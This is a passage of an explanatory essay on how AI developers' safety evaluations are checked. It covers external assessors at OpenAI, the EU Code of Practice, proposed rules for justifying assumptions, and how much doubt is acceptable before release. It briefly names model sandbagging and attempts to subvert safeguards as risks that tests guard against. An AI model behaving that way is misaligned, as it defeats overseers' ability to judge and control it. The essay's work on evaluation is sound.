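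OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside assessors reviewed its method for estimating the worst abilities that attackers could train into its gpt-oss models. The assessors did not repeat the experiments, which needed equipment that few outsiders have, but their comments led OpenAI to change the method. OpenAI published the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting others. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad set of tests and its work with external testers. The ranking is evidence of better testing, but a developer can run a broad set of tests without stating how the results support its conclusion.

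### Standards for assumptions and validity

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart argue that regulators should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. Developers may assume, for example, that they have considered all the important threats, that the test tasks are good stand-ins for the real danger, and that testers have elicited the model's full ability. Under this rule, Meta would have had to show that its set-up was adequate before using a low score as evidence of safety. Barnett and Thiergart think developers cannot yet justify many such assumptions well. They argue that development should stop if developers fail to justify their assumptions, just as it should if a test reveals an unacceptable danger.

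The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is less strict. Companies can choose to follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that pose the most serious risks, it requires evaluations with external validity, internal validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result reflects the model and not a fault in the test, and reproducibility means that others can get the same result. Testers must also try to elicit as much ability as a realistic attacker could, and guard against sandbagging. The company has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and name foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

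That last requirement would address much of Stein-Perlman's criticism, but the public might not see how companies meet it, because they send their full reports to the EU's AI Office. The Code also lets each company set its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it does not fix L. A company may even use more than one set of definitions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, notes that the company's older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

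Both approaches depend on someone checking what the company writes. Barnett and Thiergart's rule is clearer about what should happen when an assumption has no good justification, but it could stop nearly all frontier development if regulators applied it strictly. The Code allows more judgement, which makes it easier to follow but also easier to satisfy with a weak argument.

### Outside assessors

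Brundage and colleagues (2026) write that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. Contracts are part of the problem, as in the sample terms OpenAI published in 2025, which required testers to get its written approval before publishing research based on their work. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that payment never depended on the results.

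OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November 2026 that go further, because they let assessors examine internal records and publicly describe limits on their work. The assessors' tasks and terms differ.

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months; cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
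| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no payment; cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

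Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. She thinks employees are important because they can point out what assessors are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

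How much a clean report shows depends on the assessor's access to records. Suppose an assessor with the relevant records would find a serious problem 90% of the time. If the assessor always gets them, an unsafe model receives a clean report 10% of the time. If the company withholds them in half of the cases where there is a problem, and the assessor finds nothing without them, that figure rises to 55%. A clean report is then very weak evidence of safety, however skilled the assessor is.

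Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo has a similar right to explain the limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". These rights let readers discount a clean report when the company has withheld something important. They help less when assessors cannot ask for a record because they do not know it exists. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier assessment of four companies, stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Other assessors could adopt this kind of short, useful statement.

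More access would not remove every limit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Mother Jones argues that no assessment is truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what assessors can investigate. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so its tone warrants caution, but Transluce's own account confirms several of the restrictions it criticises.

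### How much doubt is acceptable

Some researchers think current evidence cannot justify deploying very capable systems. For years, companies could argue that a model was safe because it was too weak to do serious harm. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* explains why this argument would fail as models improved. Companies would then have to show that their safeguards could control a model that could do harm. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute wrote at the time that full safety cases were not yet possible for models significantly more advanced than those then available. For biology and cybersecurity, the decisions on Opus 4 and Astra suggest that companies can no longer rely on a model's weakness and must now show that their safeguards work.

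The threshold formula strongly supports this view. If releasing an unsafe model would be a million times as bad as holding back a safe one, and the prior odds are even, then R must be below one in a million. A doubt of 1 in 1,000 about an assumption that all the evidence shares would make that impossible, however many tests the company ran. People who reject the conclusion usually have to argue that the stakes or the prior odds are lower. With prior odds of 1 in 10,000, for instance, the threshold returns to 0.01, which good evidence might reach. But someone has to justify those odds with more than the tests in dispute.

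Others fear that excessive demands for proof would keep useful systems from people who need them. No test can bring R to zero, so a rule that required certainty would block every model, as it would have blocked every vaccine and aircraft. When a company holds back a model, doctors, programmers and people defending computer networks have to work without it, and customers may turn to a less careful company. OpenAI says its pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other companies were applying comparable standards. Shared rules would reduce that disadvantage for cautious companies.

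Each side is right about some systems. For a model that sorts customer complaints, L might be 10 and the prior odds of a serious flaw 1 in 20, which gives a threshold of 2. The company could then release the model even after a test result that counted slightly against it, and correct mistakes as they appeared. The same tolerance would be reckless for a system that could cause an irreversible catastrophe. Its developer should have to provide several lines of evidence that rest on different assumptions, and should not release the system if that evidence falls short.

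A company can sometimes release a model to a few users, and give the model only limited tools, rather than choose between full release and none. This reduces the harm from a mistake while the company gathers evidence from real use. Before it widens access, it needs reasons to think the model will behave the same way with more users and more powerful tools.
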